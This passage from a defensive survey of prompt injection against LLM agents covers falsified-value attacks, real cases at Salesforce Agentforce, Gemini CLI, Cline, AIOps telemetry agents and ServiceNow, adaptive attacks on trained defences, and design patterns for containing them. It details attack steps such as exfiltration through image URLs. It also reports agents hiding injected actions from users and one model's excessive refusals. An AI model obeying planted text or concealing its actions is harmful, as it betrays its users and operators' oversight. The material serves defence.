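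The form still limits what a lying customer can gain. He can choose among only six reasons, and none can get him more than the price of his own lamp. The shop can work out how much each lie would cost and ask for more evidence when the amount is large. It can't list every possible lie this way for a free-text field, where a customer might ask for anything the agent's tools can do.

Third parties can supply false values too. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes attacks that switch the agent's action from attacks that falsify a value. In its example of a falsified value, a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a planted "correction" in the transaction record changes the total. The agent makes the requested payment to the right person, but for the wrong amount.

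*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an attacker could change a recipient, an amount or some other detail of a legitimate action, using 144 cases built on AgentDojo. The attack succeeded in 93.1% of cases against Qwen3.6-27B and 57.6% against GPT-4o. Several defences designed for planted instructions still let through about 70–80% of the attacks on Qwen. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, let through fewer than 1%, but the agent then completed only 43.8% of its ordinary tasks, down from 90.3%.

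Their own defence, AuthorityFlow, decides which sources may supply which details before it examines any value. For a bank transfer, the stored payee record may supply the account number, but a stranger's note may not. AuthorityFlow then traces each value back to its source. Attack success on Qwen fell to 9.0%, and the agent completed 82.6% of its ordinary tasks. When the researchers removed the check on the source but kept the check that the text supported the value, attack success rose to 62.5%, because an attacker who plants a false value usually writes text to support it.

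These attackers could all write free text, and restricting them to typed fields would have blocked some of their methods. But an account number is a typed value, so the fraudulent one on the supplier's invoice would still pass any check on length and format. The accounts agent needs to compare it with something the supplier didn't write.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compares such values with the user's own request. Its agent commits to its actions before it reads any tool result. Ordinary code then blocks a payment or message unless the user stated each detail, such as the recipient or amount, or confirmed it when asked. In one test, the researchers planted a record that matched the user's description of the right one. Undefended agents acted on the planted record in 49 of 104 runs, and CapLite's agent did so in none.

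CapLite cut the average share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.4% to 28.1% across 15 open models, most of them small. Some tasks failed because the right value appeared only in a tool result. CapLite then asks the user to confirm, but the tests had no user to answer. An operator whose staff could answer would see a slightly smaller drop.

The method also requires a trustworthy user. The accounts agent has one in the employee, who can name the payee and the amount. The refund agent's user is the customer, who may be lying on the form, so a refund can match his request and still be based on a lie. The shop has to check his claim against records he can't write, such as the courier's.

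The driver writes the courier's records, though. Even if every field were typed, he could select "damaged in transit" for the $900 coffee machine while his friend selects "arrived damaged", and the two records would agree. But they would still have to send the shop photographs of a broken machine, because neither would have a field where they could write an exemption.

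## When automatically generated prompts still carry an attacker's words

The driver and his friend can only lie within the shop's lists because every slot in the template is typed. In many agents already in use, outsiders also have no chat window and software assembles the prompt, but at least one slot accepts free text. Researchers have used such slots to extract customer records and passwords, and in one case a real attacker probably did the same.

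### A sales form at Salesforce

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep records of customers and leads (potential customers). One feature puts a form on a company's public website and saves each submission as a lead. The stranger who fills in the form never talks to Agentforce, Salesforce's agent, but an employee can then ask it to deal with the lead.

The security company Noma tested this arrangement in 2025 and described the result in a report that Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*. A lead record has a fixed set of fields, each with a maximum length:

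| Field | Maximum characters |
|---|---|
| First name | 40 |
| Last name | 80 |
| Company | 40 |
| Email | 80 |
| Description | 42,000 |

Noma considered the first four too short for an attack. The description has room for roughly 7,000 words.

1. Noma filled in the form under an invented name and put its instructions in the description, worded mostly as questions.
2. Someone playing an employee asked Agentforce to answer this lead's questions and draft an email with the results.
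3. Agentforce looked up the record and worked through the questions. One asked for the email addresses of the company's other leads.
4. The last instruction told Agentforce to end its reply with an image. The image's web address contained the stolen email addresses, so loading the image sent them to Noma's server.

Salesforce's pages load images only from an approved list of domains, which should have stopped step 4. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5.

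A model can learn to ignore stray instructions in a record, but this attack was harder to resist because the model's own user, the employee, had told it to act on the request in the record. The model could still have detected the attack, since a stranger has no legitimate reason to see other people's addresses. Instead, Agentforce looked them up using access meant for the company's staff, like the confused deputies that Beede found in Slack.

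Salesforce took back the expired domain and began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for the agent's output, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. This blocked the route the data had taken, but strangers could still write text the agent would read. In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* described a second attack through a public lead form. This time Agentforce sent the lead data out by email, which a list of trusted web addresses doesn't restrict.

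The same researchers, from Capsule Security, found a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. Text in a SharePoint form could get Copilot to email customer data to an attacker. Both companies have patched the flaws, though the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI Agents* (2026) warns that such weaknesses are hard to remove completely.

The public record of the Copilot flaw classes it as command injection, which stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) defines as software building a command from outside input and failing to neutralise special elements in it. Prompts have no fixed set of special elements, as database queries do, because an attack can consist entirely of ordinary sentences.

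### Issue titles in software pipelines

Software projects on GitHub use workflows, which are automated jobs that start when something happens, such as a stranger reporting a bug. GitHub calls such a report an issue, and many projects now have an agent sort new ones. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes the usual prompt template as a fixed instruction to analyse the issue, followed by slots for the title and body that the reporter wrote.

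Daelman's employer, Aikido Security, found this pattern in the project for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The workflow stored the issue's title and body in variables before pasting them into the prompt. This keeps the text from running as a command, but the model still reads all of it. The agent could print text and view, comment on or edit issues. Its run also held keys to Gemini and Google Cloud, and a GitHub token with permission to change issues.

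In a private copy with test credentials, Aikido put instructions in an issue's body, and the model edited the issue to display two of the secrets. Permission to edit issues is modest and reasonable for an agent that sorts them. It was enough to expose secrets here because the run also had access to them and anyone can read a public project's issues. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

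Aikido, which sells a scanner for the problem, says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same pattern, though it confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows it found. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* independently reports widespread mistakes in how popular projects set up such agents.

Removing the template's slots for outside text may not stop an attack. By default, the GitHub versions of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex don't run for users who lack permission to change the project, but a developer can switch this protection off. Daelman reports that with it off for Claude Code, an attacker who could start the workflow could almost always leak a privileged token. This worked even when the template contained none of the attacker's text, because Claude fetched that text with its own tools.

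### The Cline incident

Cline is a coding assistant with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an agent to sort GitHub issues. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes the agent's prompt template, which had slots for the issue's number, its title and its author's username. The number must be an integer, and GitHub restricts usernames to letters, digits and hyphens, but the title can hold a sentence or two of any kind. Anyone with a GitHub account could start a run, and the agent could execute shell commands, write files and browse the web.

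Khan, a security researcher, tested an attack on his own copy of the project. The title he wrote was about 200 characters long, looked like an error message, and told the agent to install a package. Claude Opus 4.5 installed it in all of his tests. The installation ran a script Khan had chosen, which the model could not inspect first.

This is the model that resisted 99.5% of attempts in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Khan doesn't say how many tests he ran, so the rates aren't comparable, but two differences probably helped him. Coding agents routinely install packages, while most actions that Arena attackers sought were plainly harmful. His title was also part of the prompt, whereas Arena attackers wrote in tool results and files, where a model has more reason to expect stray instructions.

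Cline had restricted the workflow's GitHub token, but the shell also gave the agent access to a cache of files that the project's workflows share. A nightly release job loaded files from that cache and held the credentials for publishing Cline. An attacker could plant code in the cache, wait for the job to run it, and collect the credentials. The same credentials also worked for the main releases, so one issue title could eventually let a stranger send software to Cline's users.

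Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026. He wrote again several times, got no useful answer, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day, stopped its release jobs from using the cache and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish a version of the tool that also installed OpenClaw, the agent framework that Shapira and colleagues had tested. That version was available for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*.

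Cline called OpenClaw non-malicious, as the AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry notes. The attacker could as easily have installed something that stole passwords.

How the attacker got the token is less certain. They must have taken it before the date that Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives for the exploit, eight days after Khan published, because the agent was gone by then. Khan found release jobs that had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggests tampering with the cache. On 10 February he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials. He considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but not a proven one.

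*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, concludes that another bug hunter found Khan's test code before he published and used it against Cline's agent. If so, this is one of the few known cases in which text in a prompt slot led to harm outside a test.

Khan advised Cline to take away the agent's shell access and its ability to write files, and to keep the cache out of release jobs. He didn't suggest removing the issue title from the prompt, since an agent can hardly sort issues without reading them.

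### Error logs that strangers can write

Companies that run websites collect telemetry, which consists of event logs, measurements such as processor load, and traces of each request's path through the system. Some now have an agent read the telemetry when something breaks, find the cause, and propose or carry out a repair. An alert can start the agent, with no outsider in the conversation. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows how a visitor to the website can still get text to the agent.

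When a visitor requests a page that doesn't exist, the server logs the time, the kind of error, the visitor's network address, the page requested and the page the visitor claims to have come from. The visitor can put any text in the last two fields, but engineers log them because they help explain the error.

The researchers automated the attack:

1. A program explores the website and lists everything a visitor can do there, such as logging in or following another user.
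2. It sends faulty requests with the attacker's text in every part it can change. On a test social network, 120 requests left that text in 29 telemetry entries.
3. Enough errors set off an alert. In the tests, the threshold was more than 100 errors in a minute.
4. The alert starts the agent, which reads the logs and finds the attacker's text there. The text gives a false cause for the errors and recommends a repair, such as going back to an old version of a program with a known security hole.

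The agents could read telemetry, run shell commands and submit a solution. They proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of 180 trials, which covered three applications, two agent designs and two models. Each proposal counted as a successful attack even if nobody applied the repair, so a careful engineer might have stopped some of these attacks. But the agents often added accurate details of their own, such as the server's exact version, which would make the false diagnosis more convincing to a reviewer.

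The attacker's text offered the agent a quick way to finish its task instead of telling it to drop the task, and this seems to explain most of the attack's success. Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard injection phrases, three times each, in the setup where their own attack worked best. None succeeded, and the agent recognised more than half as malicious. But detection products from Microsoft and Meta missed all the false diagnoses, and a research detector called DataSentinel caught only 15%.

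A false diagnosis is much like the customer's lie about his lamp, but free text also lets an attacker suggest a remedy, which can be almost anything if the agent has a shell.

Even a crude restriction on the text made some difference. The attack's success rate was lowest, at 82%, on a hotel booking system, because the system's telemetry recorded only web addresses. Encoding replaced the message's spaces and punctuation with codes, which garbled it. Success also varied by model, at 96% on GPT-4o and 84% on GPT-4.1. Both models are old, and newer ones may well be less likely to act on repair advice in a log entry.

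### Masking what visitors wrote

Pasquini and colleagues then built AIOpsShield, a defence that removes the visitor's words before the agent reads a log. It relies on programs writing telemetry in a limited number of fixed patterns, which the defender can find before deploying the agent.

To find the fields that outsiders can fill, the defender runs the attack program against their own system, with a harmless unique word in place of the attacker's text. Any telemetry entry that contains the word has such a field. For each of these entries, a language model writes a pattern that separates the outsider's field from the rest, and software tests the pattern. The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 patterns.

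While the agent works, ordinary code matches each log entry against the patterns and replaces the outsider's text with a label. If a user whose name is a paragraph long fails to log in, the entry becomes a failed login by "User#12". The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers keep the original logs.

None of the attacks worked with the shield on. As with the typed fields of Jacob and colleagues, this result is convincing mainly because of the design. An attacker might find a field the defender had missed, but the defender can read the source code and usually knows the system better. The attacker might also get text past a faulty pattern, or through something other than telemetry, such as the description of a malicious tool.

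The shield seems to reduce the agent's performance only slightly, but the test was limited. With no attack, an agent fixed the simulated fault in 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 of 36 with it. The runs covered 12 fault scenarios, and in five of those the agent failed every time with or without the shield, so those five couldn't show a drop in performance. The faults were problems like a wrongly configured port, where visitors' text is irrelevant. But if a site crashed whenever a username contained an accented letter, masking the username would hide the cause.

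### Prompts written by another agent

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and one agent may write another's prompt. An outsider can't fill a slot in that prompt directly. But if the first agent reads an outsider's text and acts on it, the whole prompt it writes for the second agent can carry the outsider's instructions.

AppOmni, a security company, documented this in Now Assist, the agent system made by the business software company ServiceNow. By default, Now Assist puts agents in the same team and lets them discover one another. An attacker plants instructions in text that a fairly harmless agent will read, and that agent gets a more powerful one to copy data out or change records. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection features on. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes the same route from low privileges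 to high ones.

Aaron Costello, who leads AppOmni's research on business software, calls this "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" rather than a bug in the AI (The Hacker News, 2025). AppOmni recommends having people supervise the powerful agents, switching off the setting that lets agents override this supervision, keeping agents with different duties in separate teams, and using monitoring, which the company sells.

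An operator who reviewed only the first agent's tools would have underestimated what an attacker could do, because that agent could also use the tools of any agent it recruited. The second agent also had little reason to suspect its orders, since they came from a fellow agent. The forged board minutes in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom were passed on in much the same way, when Claudius gave them to Seymour Cash.

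Structured messages between agents help only if their fields are narrow, since injected text often got into the JSON summaries that Cheng and Tsao's agents exchanged.

### Checking a prompt field by field

In every system that strangers got into through a form, an issue title or an error log, the structured records had at least one free-text field. Text in that field looked like the organisation's own data by the time the agent read it. Agentforce read the stranger's description from the company's database, and the operations agents read the visitor's text from the company's server.

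An operator can look for this fault by asking four questions about every field that reaches the model, including the fields in tool results.

1. Who can write it? The answer should be a person outside the software, however many databases the value passed through on the way. The operator can find forgotten routes with the method behind AIOpsShield, by entering a unique harmless word everywhere an outsider can type and then searching the agent's full context for it.

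2. What type and length does ordinary code enforce? A short limit is some help, but Khan needed only about 200 characters. The four Salesforce fields that Noma dismissed as too short hold 240 between them, so an attacker might manage to spread an instruction across several, though the field names would break it up.

3. Does the model need the raw words? An agent that investigates a failed login can usually do without the text of the username, and software can mask it. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read them.

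4. What can this run do? The list should include credentials, storage that other jobs use, other agents it can call and every way it can send data out. Willison (2025) calls ForcedLeak a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for an agent that combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. If the model needs the raw words, the operator has to cut something from this list instead.

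Suppose the courier's system returns five fields when the refund agent looks up a parcel. The shop might fill in the answers like this:

| Field | Who can write it | Type and length | Does the model need the raw words? | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel number | Courier's software | 12 digits | No | Leaves it to the payment software |
| Delivery time | Driver's scanner | Date and time | No, only the value | Keeps it |
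| Outcome | Driver | One of four codes | No, only the value | Keeps it |
| Left with | Driver | Free text, 60 characters | No | Replaces it with "neighbour named" or "no name given" |
| Notes | Driver | Free text, 500 characters | In unusual cases | Removes it from any run that can pay |

The "left with" field is easy to overlook because it normally holds a name. The driver can enter fewer characters there than Khan's title needed, but the agent doesn't need to know that the neighbour is Mrs Patel.

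The couriers' notes are harder to deal with. Masking worked for telemetry because the agent could diagnose a fault without knowing what a visitor had typed. A courier's note is useful only for its content, so masking it as "Note#12" would be the same as deleting it. The shop can decide most claims without the note, using the outcome code and the customer's form. When it can't, as with the parcel that the courier delivered twice, it can pass the claim to an employee who reads the note and decides on the refund.

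The driver could exploit the refund agent's tools for more than a refund. The agent can send email, so a note might get it to send another customer's details to a stranger. It also writes a daily report. If the shop later has a second agent read those reports and settle accounts with the courier, the first agent could copy a note into its report and so pass it to an agent that pays out larger sums. The shop could prevent this by having ordinary software compile the report from the payment records.

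The answers also go out of date. The courier might add a field for drivers' comments without telling the shop. If the shop's software passes on everything except the notes, the new comments will go straight to the agent. The software should pass on only the fields the shop has checked, so that a new field stays out until someone has asked who can write it.

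## Marking untrusted text as data, and how well models respect the mark

The refund agent can settle most claims without the courier's notes, but an agent that sorts bug reports or answers email has to read what strangers write. Its developers usually leave the text in the prompt and mark it as data, hoping the model will use the information and ignore any instructions. Some marks are a few extra words in the prompt, while others depend on special training.

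### Marks that only change the prompt

An operator can mark untrusted text in several ways without retraining the model. One is to place markers called delimiters around the text and explain to the model what they mean, as in the Spotlighting method. Another is to warn the model to ignore instructions in tool results. The software can also repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the real task last.

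Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, tested all of these on AgentDojo, the standard set of agent tasks. They ran their own attack on 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the agent carried out the attacker's task.

| Model | No defence | Delimiters | Warning | Repeated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 | 56.3 | 56.9 | 41.3 |
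| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5 | 37.1 | 31.6 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5 | 36.3 | 32.2 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8 | 47.8 | 31.0 | 35.6 |

Delimiters had almost no effect. The warning helped a lot on one model and a little on another. Repeating the request helped on all four models and roughly halved the rate on two.

But repeating the request may also make the remaining attacks harder to notice. Lee and colleagues had another model judge whether each agent's final reply gave the attack away. In 2,087 successful runs of older attacks, they found that agents that returned to the user's task after carrying out the planted action tended not to mention that action in their reply, which mostly described whatever they had done last. Their own attack exploits this by telling the agent to go back to the user's task.

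Repeating the request probably affects the agent in the same way. On GPT-4o-mini, the repetition cut successful attacks from 38.5% to 18.2%, but successful attacks that the agent's reply concealed fell only from 17.9% to 15.6%. An operator who relied on the agent's reports would therefore have seen far fewer attacks, while nearly as many stayed hidden. The effect was weaker on Qwen and Gemini, and absent on Llama.

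These models are old or small, and newer ones would probably resist this attack better. But the attack used fixed wording, and a real attacker could reword it after each failure.

### StruQ's separate channel

Developers can also train a model to respect a mark. The ranking of system prompt over user over tool results is one example, called an instruction hierarchy. StruQ, short for "structured queries", adds a role meant only for untrusted data. Chen and colleagues, several of whom worked on StruQ before SecPO, describe how such a model is used and trained. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

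1. Before the shop uses the model, its developer trains it to ignore instructions planted in the data role.
2. The shop's software puts its own instructions in one message and the courier's note in another, which has the data role.
3. A library function joins the messages into one string as usual. If the library is well written, nothing in the note can become a genuine role marker, so the driver can't end the data message and start one in the shop's name. He can still type an imitation.
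4. The model reads the whole string. If the training worked, it takes the note as information about a delivery.

Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary code and reliably mark which text came from the driver. Step 4 depends on learned behaviour, so StruQ lacks the guarantee of a parameterised query.

A "structured query" is also very different from a prompt made of typed fields. A typed field would reduce the driver's note to one of four delivery codes, while StruQ's data message accepts all 500 characters, including a forged refund procedure.

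SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, train a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For Meta-SecAlign, the developer takes two unrelated tasks and plants the second task's instruction at the start or end of the first task's data. The preferred response does the first task, and the rejected one does the second.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

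In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, but they usually used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose methods not adapted to the defence. The researchers instead built attackers that could learn from their failures.

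Their automated attackers all propose texts, score how close each came to working, and revise the best ones. In the search attack, a language model rewrites promising texts, with up to 800 tries per case. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacking model is trained on the scores. A third method uses the target model's internal calculations to pick tokens, but the researchers found it unreliable and used it against only one defence. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they revised their attacks.

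The table shows the search attack's results on 80 AgentDojo cases (slightly fewer for Protect AI). Each pair of figures gives the percentage of cases in which a fixed attack worked, then the percentage in which the search found at least one working text.

| Defence | What it does | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed, search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30, 100 | 0, 75 |
| Spotlighting | Marks text with delimiters | 28, 99 | 0, 47 |
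| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21, 95 | 0, 69 |
| Protect AI | Filters out suspicious text | 15, 90 | 0, 81 |
| PromptGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 26, 94 | 0, 75 |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 0, 71 | 0, 49 |
| Model Armor | Filters out suspicious text | 28, 90 | 0, 56 |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 0, 89 | 0, 71 |

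The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who tested defences only with that attack couldn't have told whether they worked.

Part of the jump between the figures comes from retries, since the fixed attack was a single template while the search had up to 800 tries. The search rarely needed that many, and with Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries before the first success was 14.

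Nasr and colleagues say the prompt-based defences offered no more robustness than the undefended model. This understates Spotlighting's effect on GPT-5 Mini, where it cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. They believe a bigger budget would bring the rate back up, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Trained defences did no better. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, and the search attack raised this to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack beat StruQ in every case tested, mostly by imitating a system prompt, though that test only required it to make the model output a set phrase. It also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, two defences against jailbreaks.

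Many of the successful injections disguised the attacker's action as a step the user's task required, such as a security check before the agent could open a file. The model can then treat the marked text as data and still do what the attacker wants. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much against this, because the false step seems to serve that request.

The human contestants did even better than the search attack. On 29 cases that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The best individual managed 75%. Fewer than 1% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini in the contest's Spotlighting challenge, but this low rate did not stop the contestants as a group.

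### Training a small model to attack

Many criminals may be able to build such an attacker, because a small language model is enough. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained one from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models it attacked. The trained model had up to 260 tries at each combination of a user's task and an attacker's task.

The main difficulty was that nearly every early try failed. If all failures score zero, the attacker has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore had a second model compare each new text with the best one so far and estimate which was more likely to work. The attacker's reward for a text was

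R = α·r_sec + β·r_util + γ·r_pref

where r_sec measures whether the agent carried out the planted action, r_util whether it also finished the user's task, and r_pref is the second model's estimate that the new text beats the previous best. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. With r_pref in the sum, one failure can score higher than another, so the attacker can improve before it has ever succeeded.

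The trained attacker succeeded in 58% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best stock template, and in 11.5% on GPT-5-nano, compared with 1.6%. It also succeeded in 21.9% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, on which the templates failed completely.

Attacks on Meta-SecAlign have succeeded about 2%, 22% or 96% of the time, depending on the attacker. The search attack that reached 96% had more tries than the trained attacker, used a much more capable model to write its attacks, and saw the agent's full output. The tests also used different cases, but the attacker clearly matters a great deal.

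The trained attacker needs to know whether the planted action happened. Someone stealing money usually finds this out. It is harder to know whether the agent also finished the user's task, but the reward doesn't have to include that. The trained attacker's texts also often worked on other models and tasks, which makes it easier to practise on a copy of the agent.

### SecPO trains on stronger attacks

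Chen and colleagues developed SecPO partly in response to these results. They found that the attacks used to train Meta-SecAlign were too weak, and that its training objective kept the new model close to the original, which readily followed injected instructions.

The objective shows how this happens. Write x_inj for an input with a planted instruction, y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one. π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. Meta-SecAlign minimises

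−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x_inj) / π₀(y_w | x_inj)] − β log [π(y_l | x_inj) / π₀(y_l | x_inj)] )

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the new model favours the right response more strongly than the original did on the same input. If the original usually obeyed the injection, the new model can reach a low loss just by obeying it less often.

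SecPO replaces x_inj in the two π₀ terms with x_clean, the same input without the planted instruction. The new model then has to match how the original would have behaved without the attack. This puts more weight on the examples where an injection changed the original model's preference most.

To make the training attacks stronger, an attacking model writes eight injections for each training example, a judge scores them, and the attacker revises the best. After 30 rounds, or 240 injections, the strongest one goes into the training data. The researchers generated these attacks against a small Llama model, then reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B.

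They tested the result with three attackers they hadn't used in training. Two are search methods, one of them a reproduction of Nasr and colleagues' method. The third, PISmith, uses reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of 1,024 instruction-following examples on which at least one attempt worked against Qwen3.6-27B.

| Attacker and tries per example | Meta-SecAlign | With stronger practice attacks | With SecPO's objective as well |
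|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, 800 | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| TAP search, 800 | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| PISmith, 10 | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Both changes mattered. The protection also carried over to agents, although the training examples contained no tool use. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 78.8% to 8.8%. On DTaP, a set of 1,838 more realistic attacks on agents, it was 7.6%, compared with 45.9% for Meta-SecAlign. The model did about as well as the undefended one on ordinary tasks. This is good evidence that training can protect a model against attackers it didn't include, which *The Attacker Moves Second* gave reason to doubt.

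It also raised the average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo from $5.92 to $34.90. That is still cheap for a driver who wants a $900 refund, although he would probably pay for many failed attacks first. Chen and colleagues also released a cheaper version of the search, which can make 800 tries at each of the 80 AgentDojo cases for less than $200 in total.

The attacks that still worked often resembled the driver's note. In one, the user asked an agent to repair a software environment, and the project's README listed an extra piece of code as a requirement for passing the tests. The agent made the repair and also wrote the code, which used a weak cryptographic hash. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might have had no reason to look further.

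SecPO assumes that the software can label every piece of text correctly and that the user is honest. It trains models to ignore planted instructions, but users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document. In Noma's attack on Agentforce, the employee told the agent to answer the questions in a stranger's record. Labelling that record as data wouldn't have specified which questions the agent was allowed to answer. Chen and colleagues consider this problem unsolved.

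A model can also be too cautious. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDyn, where agents have to change their plans based on what they read, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to excessive refusals.

### Injection figures in system cards

AI developers publish their own injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, averaged over queries, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser. The table converts all the figures to attack success rates.

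| Model | Setting and safeguards | What the rate counts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Queries | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | One attempt | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | Any of 15 attempts | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
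| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, in Anthropic's own software | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, reasoning on, no safeguards | Attempts | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards on | Attempts | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, safeguards on | Any of 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |

Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% aren't directly comparable because they come from different attacks on different tasks. OpenAI's attacks came from GPT-Red, whose approach OpenAI also uses to train Astra. That training may generalise well, as SecPO's did, but a test with a related attacker can't show how well.

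Failure rates depend just as much on the setting. Opus 4.8 had a 0.5% failure rate for single attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark and a 31.5% rate in a browser without safeguards. Comparing Opus 4.8 in one setting with a competitor in another could put either model ahead. Some figures also measure the model alone, while others include filters and other protections that an operator building its own agent might not get.

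The unit of measurement can also mislead readers, because the same attacks usually produce a higher success rate per scenario than per attempt. OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-5.5 reported resistance to known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models score too highly for it to distinguish between them.

Comparing models on the same test is more useful. Sol and Astra were given the same OpenAI evaluations, so the improvement between them is probably real, even if some of it comes from training against similar attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark also supports ranking Opus 5 above Sol for the attacks it contains.

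The browser test's result of zero doesn't rule out a success rate of around 2.3%. If an attack worked that often, a test of 129 randomly chosen scenarios would still find no successes about 5% of the time. The result is even weaker evidence about scenarios unlike the ones Anthropic chose.

### What a low rate is good for

If 1,000 crude injections reached an agent in a year and were about as effective as those in OpenAI's tests, about 38 would succeed at Sol's rate and about two at Astra's. An operator can get this improvement by switching models, and can put untrusted text in its proper role with very little work. These two steps may be enough protection for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check.

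An attacker who keeps trying discards the attacks that fail and sends more of those that work, so his chance of eventually succeeding can exceed the average success rate. Delimiters and trained roles don't limit how much the refund tool can pay out, so the shop still needs its limit in the payment software, however well the model scores.

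## Letting an agent read untrusted text without letting that text choose its actions

Training makes a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but a designer can also assume that the model will sometimes obey and build the agent around that assumption. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states the principle behind such designs. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The refund agent may read the driver's note, but nothing in the note should then be able to cause a payment.

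The principle also covers what the agent writes, since a link in a reply can leak data and a false report can mislead the next agent. Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suggests a worst-case assumption, much like David C's, that an attacker who gets any text into a prompt controls everything the model outputs next, including its tool calls.

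### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to apply the principle:

1. Action selector: the model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result. A customer's message might get him a link to his last order or to the password settings, but nothing outside the set.
2. Plan then execute: the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. A planted calendar entry could change the wording of an email to the user's boss, but couldn't send it to anyone else.
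3. Map-reduce: a separate model without tools reads each document and returns something narrow, such as whether the file is an invoice. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers.
4. Dual LLM: a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing what they contain.
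5. Code then execute: the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program, which can call both tools and quarantined models.
6. Context minimisation: software deletes text from the context once the agent has used it. If a customer's request for a car quote becomes a database query, the software can remove the request before the model writes its reply, so his arguments for a discount go with it.

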